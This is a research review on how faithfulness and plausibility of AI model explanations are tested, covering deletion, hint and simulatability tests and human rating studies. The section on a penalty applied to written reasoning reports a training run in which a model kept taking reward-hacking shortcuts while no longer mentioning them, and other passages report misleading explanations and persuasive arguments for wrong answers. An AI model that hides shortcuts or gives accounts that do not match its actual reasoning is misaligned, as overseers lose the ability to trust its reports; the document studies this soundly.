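Attention weights are numbers inside the model that control how much it draws on each word. Gradients measure how sensitive the answer is to a small change in each word's internal representation. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple surrogate to the results. Attention weights came closest to the words people had marked, but LIME did best on both deletion scores. LIME beat attention on comprehensiveness on all seven datasets, while attention agreed better with people on five, so on those five, using agreement with people to test faithfulness would have favored the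 less faithful method.

Some systems in the benchmark consist of one network that selects part of the text and another that answers from the selection. DeYoung and colleagues regard these selections as faithful by construction, because the second network receives nothing else. Yet on yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, the best of these systems scored only 0.13 out of 1 for overlap with the words people marked. It also got many of the questions wrong, so some of its selections were probably just bad evidence.

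In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) tried a deletion test on language models' own rationales. They asked models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 to list the most important words in a text, masked those words, and checked whether the answer changed. One task was to compare "Two racers race on motorcycles" with "Two people are racing cars". The sentences contradict each other until "motorcycles" and "cars" are masked, so a model that relied on those words should then change its answer.

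By this test, the words that models listed were less faithful than those that attribution methods picked out. However, the open models did little better than chance on two of the three tasks until the researchers trained them further. A model that gives every input the same answer will keep giving that answer no matter which words are removed. Fayyaz and colleagues suspect that low accuracy explains why earlier studies were inconclusive.

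The electrician's bank could run a similar test on the explanations it might send her. Replacing her card balance and the age of her account with typical values would change her score a lot, while replacing her income figures would change almost nothing. The test would therefore show that the income letter is inaccurate. But it would give the 400-row score sheet and the card letter the same result because both identify the same two factors, even though only the card letter is useful to her.

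### Planting a hint

A deletion test needs a rationale that points to particular parts of the input, which a language model's prose often doesn't do. Hint tests avoid this problem by giving the model a reason to choose a particular answer, so the researcher already knows what that reason is. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor believes the answer is A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful account of its reasoning should mention it. Turpin and colleagues published a test of this kind in 2023.

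Suppose, as an invented example, that a researcher adds hints to 200 questions. The model switches to the hinted answer on 50 of them, and its reasoning mentions the hint in 15 of those cases:

rate of admitted hint use = 15 / 50 = 30%

The other 150 questions do not count, because there is no evidence that the hint affected the answer. The method is useful because the researcher knows one real cause of the answer, which is almost never true otherwise. But it checks only that cause, so a trace that mentions the professor could still be wrong about everything else.

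Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that hint tests stop working as models improve, because a strong model rarely falls for the hint. If it switched its answer on only 2 of the 200 questions, researchers would have just two cases in which to check whether it admits using the hint, and would learn almost nothing about its explanations in general. Tests that look for errors in a model's reasoning have the same weakness. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission, in its 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no viable dedicated tests of reasoning faithfulness.

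The rate also depends on what counts as admitting the hint, so two researchers could report very different rates for the same traces. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) left hint tests out of its comparison of faithfulness measures for this reason. A trace might read, "The professor thinks it is A. Working through the algebra, I also get A." A lenient judge would count this as an admission because it mentions the hint, but a strict judge would not, because it presents the algebra as the deciding reason.

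### Predicting the model's answer to a similar case

Mayne and colleagues propose a different test, a form of simulatability. If an explanation correctly describes how a model makes decisions, someone who reads it should be better at predicting what the model will do in similar cases. The test does not depend on catching the model in a mistake.

In one example, a model assesses two patients for heart disease. The patients differ only in age, and the model gives different answers, so age must have mattered. An explanation of the first answer that mentions age would help an observer predict the second.

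The test has four steps:

1. A reference model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a counterfactual, which is a similar question with one or two details changed.
3. An AI model acting as the predictor sees the original question and answer and guesses how the reference model will answer the counterfactual. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The reference model answers the counterfactual, which shows whether the guesses were right.

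The score is called Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.78, the gain is 0.08 out of a possible 0.30, so NSG is 0.08/0.30, or about 0.27. The explanations removed about 27% of the predictor's errors. Dividing by the possible gain makes it easier to compare tasks of different difficulty. A rise from 0.90 to 0.92 is only a quarter as large, but its NSG is 0.20. A negative score means the explanations made predictions worse.

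The choice of counterfactuals matters because unrealistic ones can creep in. Earlier researchers inserted random words into questions or asked a language model to rewrite them, which sometimes produced nonsense, such as medically inconsistent patient records. Mayne and colleagues instead used seven real datasets, on subjects such as diabetes, breast cancer, income and moral dilemmas, and drew 1,000 pairs of similar cases from each. They tested 18 reference models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Five models, some of them also among the 18, acted as predictors.

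Explanations from every reference model raised the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, for an NSG of 11% to 37%. NSG varied more by subject, from 6% on the moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. The conclusion was the same when the predictors saw the reference model's reasoning trace instead of the explanation it wrote for users.

But Mayne and colleagues classed about 5% to 15% of explanations as highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men, so the stated principle could not have been the whole reason for its first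 answer.

In the income task, misleading explanations were more common when the two cases differed in education or occupation, which are legitimate grounds for predicting income, but not when they differed in sex, race or age, where a model might have a social bias to hide. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the relevant facts.

### What a good prediction score proves

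An explanation could help a predictor without revealing anything about the reference model's inner workings. For example, any sensible commentary on a heart patient might remind the predictor that age matters. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model that had given the same answer but came from a different family.

The reference models' own explanations produced a higher NSG than other models' explanations in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models'. The advantage held even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack.

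In the same figures, outsiders' explanations achieved about nine-tenths as much as the model's own. The outsiders had no access to the reference model's computation, so self-knowledge isn't needed to explain most of the improvement. Wang raised a similar problem about rationales for human decisions, where a good storyteller may do as well as someone who knows the real cause. A model's NSG is therefore better evidence that its explanations are informative about its behaviour than that they report what produced its answers. The few extra points from its own explanations are stronger evidence of faithfulness than the total.

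Those few points count against an argument by Herrewijnen and colleagues, who doubt that self-explanations can be introspective because a model generates them by the same process as its answers and has no access to information about that process. A model that writes a reasoning trace could get some of that information by rereading it, but the Gemma 3 models, which do not write a separate trace, also had an advantage of 1.7 points over outsiders. They seem to have had at least a little access to what drove their answers.

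The predictors were all language models, so the study shows that the explanations contain useful information about the reference model, but not that people would find that information or use it well. Testing that would take experiments with people as predictors. A language model might work out that "rev_util_90d" means the share of a credit limit in use over 90 days, so the electrician's score sheet could get a high NSG and still be useless to her.

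A reader who can predict a model's answers perfectly may not make better decisions with it. A doctor who learns that a model weights age heavily can predict its diagnosis of an older patient, but she still needs to know whether that diagnosis is right. If the model weights age too heavily, an accurate explanation will help her predict its wrong answers as reliably as its right ones. The explanation will improve her decisions only if she knows enough medicine to see that the weight is too high.

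### Assumptions about how models behave

Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind tests of faithfulness. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that none of them holds for language models.

One assumption behind these tests is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Herrewijnen and colleagues reply that even a single language model can give different answers and explanations when given the same prompt twice, so a single run is weak evidence.

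Researchers can deal with part of this problem by running the model many times and measuring how much its answers vary. Mayne and colleagues did so for two of their reference models. They worked out the best NSG that a predictor could achieve if it always guessed the model's most common answer:

| Reference model | Measured NSG | Highest achievable NSG |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 35.6% | 77.8% |
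| Gemma 3 27B | 34.9% | 91.0% |

Random variation thus accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and about a seventh of Gemma's. The explanations also left out a good deal that was predictable.

Another assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that trivial changes to a prompt, such as removing a comma, can change a language model's answer. A deletion test might therefore attribute a change to the missing word when the odd gap it left was the cause. DeYoung and colleagues used random deletion for comparison, which shows roughly how much of the effect comes from damaging the text. On film reviews, random deletion scored 0.058 for comprehensiveness and LIME scored 0.187, so damage alone does not explain LIME's result. Using real records avoids broken sentences,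 but the prediction test still assumes that a model applies much the same criteria to two patients who differ in one or two details.

The third assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. A review that calls a film "boring and dull" can easily break this assumption. If either word is enough for a negative verdict, deleting only one will change nothing because the other is still there. The model may have used both, yet each would get a score near zero. Deleting both would reveal their effect, but a long text has too many combinations of words to test them all.

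Herrewijnen and colleagues add that a language model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. Some models still label a review positive or negative after researchers have removed every word that expresses an opinion. This isn't obviously a fault in the test, though. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that if a model says it relied on the word "boring" and gives the same answer without it, its explanation may simply be unfaithful. An unchanged answer has several possible causes, and the deletion score does not distinguish between them.

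### Whether better scores on one test carry over to others

If all these tests measured the same property, a model that improved on one should improve on the rest. Sun and colleagues checked this with a method called FaithMATE, which also forms a chapter of the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. They compared six measures of how faithful a reasoning trace is:

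| Measure | What the researchers do | Expected result if the trace is faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut the trace short and ask for an answer | The answer changes |
| Adding a mistake | Put an error into one step and let the model continue | The answer changes |
| Filler | Replace the trace with meaningless symbols | The answer changes |
| Paraphrasing | Reword the start of the trace and let the model continue | The answer stays the same |
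| Attribution | Compare which input words influence the trace and which influence the answer | The same words influence both |
| Unlearning | Make the model forget the knowledge behind one step | The answer changes |

Most of these tests change the trace or compare it with the input. Unlearning instead changes the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. If a trace has five steps, and unlearning the knowledge behind two of them changes the answer, the trace scores 2/5.

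None of the measures is perfect. For example, if a model corrects a mistake inserted into its trace, it will keep its original answer, and the test will count the trace as less faithful even though the model was following it closely.

Sun and colleagues used three small open models and two sets of multiple-choice questions, one on elementary science and the other on logic. For each question, they had a model write several traces and scored them on one measure. They trained the model on the best-scoring traces, and in some runs also trained it to avoid the worst. Then they tested the trained model on the other measures.

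Training on one of the four measures that alter the trace improved the score on another of the four in 96 of 144 cases. Chance alone would produce an improvement in about half the cases, so the measures are related, but only weakly. Some pairs conflicted. For example, training on the inserted-mistake test made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because a model scores well on the paraphrasing test by ignoring changes to its trace, but on the other three by responding to them.

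Training on the unlearning measure improved the measures based on the trace and input in 47 of 55 cases. Training on those measures improved the unlearning measure in 40 of 48 cases, but the size of the gain varied more. All the changes were small. On the science questions, even training directly on the unlearning measure raised that score by only about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

One question asked for a good strategy to improve health, and the right answer was a spa trip. Before training, the model chose the spa trip but wrote that its main benefit might have little to do with general health. After training, it chose the same answer and justified it with a fact given in the question, that rest is good for health. The second trace fits the answer better, but a model could learn to write better justifications for answers it reaches in some other way, and reading the trace does not rule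 this out.

Sun and colleagues show only how far the six measures agree; they do not claim that any of them is valid. A developer who reports that a new model is "more faithful" should therefore say which test it improved on. The study covers small models and multiple-choice questions, so the results may differ for larger models or open-ended tasks.

They also decided against a user study, citing Jacovi and Goldberg's argument against using human opinion to judge faithfulness. That argument does not apply to testing whether the new traces help people make better decisions, which the study did not test.

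### A penalty that fell on written reasoning

Training can also unintentionally make a trace less faithful. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing the task properly.

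*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The training run was small and was not part of any model that Google released. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, so anyone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the penalty was working. But features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

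If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common:

(1.26 × 36.4) / 11.2 ≈ 4.1

On the same assumption, the number of shortcuts the model mentioned fell by only about a tenth. The 61% figure therefore mostly reflects a change in how the model wrote about shortcuts.

Google also examined a comparable run in which it had hidden the model's thoughts. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the fall. Dragan and Popa cite this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

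## What people's ratings of explanations measure

The simplest way to involve readers in an evaluation is to ask them what they think of an explanation. As an easier substitute, researchers also check how closely the explanation matches one a person gave. Both methods measure plausibility, and neither requires anyone to rerun the model or make a decision.

### Ratings and reference rationales

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review of papers that proposed new explainable AI (XAI) methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation, 68 measured plausibility, making it the most common of the review's twelve criteria.

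In a rating study, people read an explanation and rate how much they agree with a statement such as "This explanation helped me understand why the model gave its answer", usually on a five-point scale. Readers can report whether they feel they understand, but they can't compare the explanation with the model's computation.

The substitute needs a reference rationale, such as the words that a person marked as evidence for the right answer. A common score divides the overlap by the total:

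overlap score = words that both marked / words that either marked

Suppose a person marked "boring" in the review "The movie was boring but visually ok". An explanation that highlights "boring" scores 1, and one that highlights "boring" and "movie" scores 1/2. If a faulty model based its verdict on "movie" alone, a faithful explanation would highlight "movie" and score 0, although the developer could see from it exactly what was wrong.

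Researchers measure how similar a prose explanation is to one that a person wrote. BERTScore, for example, compares a language model's internal representations of the words in each, so it gives some credit for synonyms. Explanations score higher on similarity when they give the reasons a person would have given, whereas readers mostly give high ratings to explanations that are clear and fit their expectations.

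### Testing human rationales on models

If human rationales are the standard for models' explanations, their own scores on tests of faithfulness matter. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, ran the deletion tests from ERASER on rationales that people had marked in six datasets. They reversed the sufficiency score so that a high value is good on both tests.

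The human rationales often scored poorly. Their comprehensiveness was only about 0.3 to 0.5 with RoBERTa, the most accurate of the four models tested. On most of the datasets, they were also less sufficient for RoBERTa than for simpler, less accurate models.

Some of the failures came from the way people mark text. In one example, the model had to check the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The annotator marked the release date in the source but left out the album's title, which a human reader would take for granted. Without the title, the model's confidence fell to nearly zero, and the rationale scored 0.005 for sufficiency. In another example, a Wikipedia comment contained two insults and the annotator marked only one. Deleting the marked insult made almost no difference, because the other was enough for the model to classify the comment as an attack.

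Other failures came from the tests. When a comment contained no attack, annotators marked nothing. The model assumed that a comment was harmless unless it found an insult, so it gave much the same answer to a blank text. One of these empty rationales therefore scored 0.971 for sufficiency. Carton and colleagues correct for this by comparing each result with the model's answer to a blank text. Their correction is equivalent to:

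adjusted sufficiency = 1 − (fall in probability with the rationale alone / fall in probability with a blank text)

Suppose a model gives "harmless" a probability of 0.97 for the full comment and 0.95 for a blank text. Replacing the comment with an empty rationale is the same as replacing it with a blank text, so the probability falls by 0.02 in both cases and the adjusted score is 0. The unadjusted score would be 0.98.

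Even after the correction, the scores differed widely between datasets and between types of answer. An explanation method could therefore match the human markings perfectly and still do badly on faithfulness. This is possible because the annotators marked evidence for the right answer and knew nothing about the model.

Plausibility and faithfulness can still improve together. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that human evaluators generally found more faithful explanations less redundant and more helpful, but concludes that the two properties don't necessarily improve together, so researchers have to measure both.

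### Highly rated explanations and their usefulness to a model

In *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022) compared people's ratings of explanations with how useful the explanations were to another model. They trained two versions of GPT-2, an early language model, to explain the answers to common-sense questions. One version only wrote explanations, while the other also chose an answer. A separate model, BERT, then answered the questions with the help of the explanations. "Utility" in the title means the benefit to BERT, so the study does not show whether the explanations would help a person.

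Three of the researchers rated 200 sets of explanations by answering yes or no to five questions. The table gives the share of yes answers to four of the questions, along with the similarity scores and BERT's accuracy.

| | Model that only explains | Model that also answers | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the answer | 51% | 32% | 68% |
| Is factually correct | 44% | 33% | 59% |
| Gives valid reasoning | 29% | 11% | 49% |
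| Adds new information | 13% | 21% | 17% |
| Similarity to human-written text (BERTScore) | 0.31 | 0.25 | – |
| BERT's accuracy with the explanations | 46.0% | 46.8% | 94.5% |

Without explanations, BERT got 33.8% right. Both sets of generated explanations helped it by about the same amount, although raters judged one set to be much better than the other. The human-written explanations helped far more, but some state that an option is wrong, which reveals the answer.

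Kunz and colleagues suggest that the lower-rated explanations helped because they introduced new words, even though most of the new information was false. One question asked how an archaeologist felt on seeing artifacts he knew were fake, and the option being considered was "painful memories". The higher-rated explanation was that painful memories are not a feeling, which is sensible. The lower-rated one was that a person who fears being embarrassed is called a bad person, which is nonsense, but the word "embarrassed" may have pointed BERT towards a better option.

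These were small models even in 2022. On a second dataset, which had simpler questions about pairs of sentences, the generated explanations made BERT slightly less accurate than it was without them. The study shows that people's ratings don't always reflect how much an explanation helps another model, but larger models might give a different result.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, found a sharper conflict. They trained four small language models to answer questions about events that overlap in time, using one of four kinds of text as training material:

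- reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model
- summaries of those traces
- post-hoc explanations based on the traces
- short, correct traces that a program had assembled from the relevant facts

R1's own traces produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases. The program's correct traces were among the worst for training.

The researchers also recruited 100 people and showed each of them five examples of one kind of text. Their ratings ran the other way:

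| Statement or question (scores from 1 to 5) | R1 traces | Summaries | Post-hoc explanations | Correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step was easy to follow | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Consistent with the facts provided | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

For the item the study calls "faithfulness", people rated how consistent the trace was with the facts by comparing it with a passage of text. Their ratings cannot show whether the trace describes what produced R1's answer.

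Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use traces to improve models and write separate explanations for users. Such explanations would be easier to read but may be less faithful to the model's reasoning. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping team, found a similar preference. People rated 83% of one-sided post-hoc explanations as helpful, but only 56.5% of raw traces.

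### Disagreement between raters

A rating also depends on who gives it. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend that researchers record raters' expertise and report the results accordingly. If a study averages the scores of nine lay people and one doctor, the doctor's objection to a medical explanation will hardly show.

People with similar expertise can disagree too. The three raters in the study by Kunz and colleagues all knew the tasks well, but they often disagreed about whether human-written explanations, which researchers usually treat as the standard, gave valid reasoning. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.18 for the common-sense questions and −0.06 for the sentence pairs. They agreed much more about the generated explanations, with scores of about 0.4 to 0.65.

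Some of this disagreement comes from careless writing in the datasets, but some is legitimate. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of hate speech, where annotators with different backgrounds may read the same message differently and give different reasons for the same label. Using a single reference rationale treats only one of those readings as correct.

The same thing happens with simpler texts. If a review calls a film "boring and dull", one annotator might mark "boring" and another "dull". An explanation that highlights "dull" scores 1 against the second annotator's rationale and 0 against the first's. Collecting several rationales for each text would reduce this problem, but the score would still not test faithfulness, because all the rationales would come from people.

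### Ratings compared with performance on a real decision

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether ratings predict which explanation helps people more. Participants saw 24 photographs of plates of food. For each plate, a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients, and it was right 75% of the time.

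The AI gave two kinds of explanation. One showed four photographs of plates of food it had classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. In one case, the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and a participant could notice the mistake by comparing the photographs.

The researchers ran two experiments. In the first, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would say, a test of simulatability. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves with the AI's help, and 65 of them saw both kinds of explanation.

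| Measure | Predicting the AI's answer | Making the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | Photographs (3.55 against 3.40) | Ingredients (3.68 against 3.44) |
| Overall preference | Photographs (62% of people) | Ingredients (63%) |
| More helpful | Not measured | Ingredients (68%) |
| Accuracy overall | Tie (64% each) | No significant difference |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | No significant difference (40% and 41%) | Photographs (63% against 48%) |

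People making a real decision preferred the ingredient list, trusted it more and called it more helpful, but they caught more of the AI's mistakes with the photographs. This advantage did not appear in the prediction task, where people trusted the photographs more and preferred them to the list.

Because each question had only two possible answers, the figures also give each explanation's discrimination, or how well it helped people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. With the photographs, people accepted 78% of the right answers and 37% of the wrong ones, a difference of 41 points. With the ingredient list, they accepted 81% and 52%, a difference of 29 points. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the AI was usually right and the ingredient list led people to accept slightly more of its right answers.

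People who saw explanations gave the AI higher helpfulness ratings than people who saw only its answers (3.78 against 3.26), and they also made more correct decisions (74% against 68%). In this experiment, ratings correctly indicated that having some explanation was better than having none. But they did not work for choosing between two explanations, which is what developers often use them for.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort explains the difference between the tasks. People predicting the AI's answer have to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can skim it and accept the AI's advice. Participants in the prediction task said that the ingredient list took more thought. Those in the decision task may have avoided that effort and assumed that an AI able to name the ingredients was competent.

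A smaller study with 11 people gives this some support. They made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the photographs, as people had in the prediction task. Thinking aloud, a common method for studying how people use software, may have changed their preferences.

### Persuasive arguments for right and wrong answers

A plausible explanation can also change how much people believe the answer. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, studied this with 100 common-sense questions, each paired with its right answer and with one wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each answer. People then rated how likely the answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

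One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right answer was the bedroom. GPT-4o argued for this answer by saying that a bedroom is a private space, and against it by saying that people in many households share bedrooms, so privacy is hard to ensure. Neither argument added any facts about the person in the question.

The researchers collected 3,000 human ratings and compared them with ratings from an earlier study, in which people saw no arguments. These are the averages for the half of the questions that dealt with social situations:

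| What people saw | Right answers | Wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | 4.11 | 2.34 | 1.77 |
| Argument for the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 |
| Argument against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 |
| Both arguments | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 |

Arguments against an answer lowered its rating whether it was right or wrong, and arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers. In every case, the difference between the ratings of right and wrong answers shrank. The same happened on the other half of the questions, which tested general knowledge. People already knew most of the answers, so the arguments mainly gave them reasons to doubt what they knew.

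People rated right answers lower when they saw arguments for them. Palta and colleagues suggest that people expect a speaker to say no more than necessary, so when someone argues that an obvious fact is plausible, listeners may conclude that it is only plausible. Alternatively, the people in the earlier study may have been more generous raters, but that would not explain why wrong answers were rated higher when people saw arguments for them.

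The researchers also collected 13,600 ratings from 17 language models. These ratings moved in the same directions as people's, except that arguments for right answers raised the models' ratings. Replacing human raters with language models would therefore not remove the problem.

Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, looked only at explanations for wrong answers. They picked the second-best answer to 500 common-sense questions and told three language models to convince an audience that it was definitely correct. People rated how convincing each answer was before and after reading the explanation:

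| Model that wrote the explanation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 |
| Claude | 3.66 | 3.72 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.74 | 3.84 |

All three increases were statistically significant, but only GPT-4's was large. The "before" scores are a reason for caution because they differ by 0.78 between models, more than any of the three increases. People gave these scores before reading any explanation, so they should have been about the same for all three models. Ajwani and colleagues acknowledge that their raters often disagreed.

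People also gave GPT-4's explanations 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness, although every one of them defended a wrong answer. That is possible because an explanation can mislead by leaving things out. GPT-4 Turbo searched samples of 100 explanations from each model for ten persuasion strategies. These were the most common in the explanations for the common-sense questions:

| Strategy | GPT-4 | Claude | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
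|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting the answer as better than its rivals | 90% | 79% | 82% |
| Selecting favourable evidence | 79% | 69% | 67% |
| Selecting favourable facts | 67% | 72% | 69% |
| Reframing the question | 48% | 57% | 53% |
| Sounding more confident than the evidence allows | 38% | 65% | 39% |
| Building a detailed scenario | 63% | 28% | 32% |

Logical fallacies were less common, at 10% to 28%, and appeals to authority were rare. On a second task, identifying how two sentences were related, more than 90% of the explanations reframed the question.

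The instructions asked for one-sided arguments, so these figures do not show how often models use such strategies unprompted. The researchers also did not count the strategies in explanations for right answers, but they expect to find them there too. If so, a reader could not use them to spot wrong answers.

### The case against plausibility as a target

Many developers measure plausibility and also choose or train explanation methods to increase it. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* argues against this by comparing an explanation method to a telescope, which is meant to show what is there. Judging the method by how closely its output matches human reasons is like judging a telescope by whether the stars appear where the astronomer expected them.

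The paper accepts that rewarding plausibility during training can teach the AI to use the same evidence as people, which may improve its answers. But if only the explanation method changes, the AI makes the same mistakes as before. A method that makes all explanations more plausible will therefore also make the explanations for those mistakes more plausible.

The paper checked this on an AI that graded brain tumours from scans, using 16 methods for highlighting the important parts of a scan. Methods whose explanations were more plausible on average also produced a larger number of misleading ones, meaning plausible explanations for predictions that were probably wrong. This follows almost directly from the definition of "misleading", so the data illustrate the argument more than they test it.

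The paper also proves a theorem about people and AI working together. It assumes that a person either accepts the AI's answer or makes the decision alone, and is more likely to accept if the explanation is plausible. If plausibility has nothing to do with whether the AI is right, the person accepts the same share, a, of right and wrong answers. The accuracy of the two together is then:

a × AI's accuracy + (1 − a) × person's accuracy

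This is a weighted average, so it can't be higher than the accuracy of the better of the two working alone. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and the person 70%. If the person accepts 90% of the AI's answers, together they will be right 79% of the time. More plausible explanations could raise this to at most 80%.

The result changes if explanations are more plausible when the AI is right. Suppose the person now accepts 95% of the AI's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 cases, she accepts 76 right answers and 8 wrong ones. She decides the other 16 alone and gets about 11 of them right, for a total of about 87 right answers. She benefits from the difference between the two acceptance rates, which is discrimination as defined earlier.

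The argument depends on people accepting more answers when the explanations are plausible. As evidence, the paper reanalyses a study in which 35 neurosurgeons graded tumours with the AI's help. They rated the plausibility of its explanations 6.45 out of 10 on average when their final decision agreed with the AI, and 3.82 when it did not. But a surgeon who had already reached the same diagnosis would probably find the explanation more convincing, so the higher ratings may be partly a result of agreement rather than a cause of it.

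Language models can learn to produce plausible reasoning in much the same way. Developers often train them with a reward model, which scores responses in place of a human judge. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) tested models on prompts that included the solution to the problem. The solution improved their performance, but their reasoning traces seldom mentioned it. Using the reward model to guide their responses widened this gap between what helped the models and what they reported. Someone who sees only a convincing derivation has no reason to mark it down for leaving out where the answer came from.

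### Why readers still need to follow an explanation

However, an explanation cannot help anyone who does not understand it. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that the most faithful explanations are often the least accessible to people without technical training. They suggest that a language model could put a technical explanation into plain words, with a separate check on the result because the model might leave out causes or invent them. The electrician's 400-row score sheet needs to be reworded and checked in this way.

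According to *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, plausible explanations are usually easy to understand, but implausible ones can be too. In the paper's example, an AI correctly identifies a bee in a photograph but highlights the flowers. The highlighting alone is puzzling, but if a caption says that the AI relied on the flowers, readers can see what it did and that this is a bad way to recognise a bee. The explanation is clear and useful because it doesn't match how a person would identify the bee.

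The reply is therefore a good reason to make explanations clear, but a poor reason to make them match what readers expect. Ratings often mix clarity with how well an explanation fits expectations. The letters about the electrician's income and her card balance are equally easy to read, but the income letter might score higher because it gives the reason people expect from a bank. Asking readers whether they could follow each sentence would be fairer than asking whether the explanation was convincing. Developers could also use ratings to choose among explanations that have passed a test of faithfulness, much as Herman proposed making an explanation accurate before simplifying it.

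The 2023 paper proposes keeping plausibility as a way to help people spot mistakes. Developers would then want explanations that are convincing when the AI is right and unconvincing when it is wrong. In an earlier study by the same researchers, which also used brain scans, the correlation between plausibility and the quality of the AI's decisions was only about 0.3 to 0.4. A doctor who trusted the convincing explanations would still have accepted many mistakes.

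## Experiments on what readers learn from an explanation

Unlike ratings, which record people's opinions of an explanation, experiments on learning test what people can do with it. In some experiments, readers try to predict a model's answers or work out how it reached them. In others, they try to answer the model's question themselves. Readers who succeed at one kind of task may not succeed at the other.

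### Predicting a model's answers

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations help people predict the outputs of two small models. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The 32 participants were students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics.

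In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of a model's answers and then predicted its answers to new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted its answers to the new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they saw one case with the model's answer and predicted its answer to an edited version, first without and then with an explanation of the original answer.

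In some earlier studies, people saw an explanation of a model's answer and had to predict that same answer. This can make the task trivial. LIME, for example, displays the model's predicted probability, which gives the answer away. Hase and Bansal explained only cases other than the ones students had to predict. They also chose cases on which the model was wrong half the time, so students could not do well by working out the right answer and assuming the model would give it too.

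The table shows how much students' accuracy changed, in percentage points, after they saw the explanations. The first two columns of figures group the responses by type of data, and the last two group the same responses by type of test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (weights for a few features) | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
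| Anchor (a rule that nearly guarantees the answer) | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype (the most similar known case) | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary (edits that flip the answer) | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

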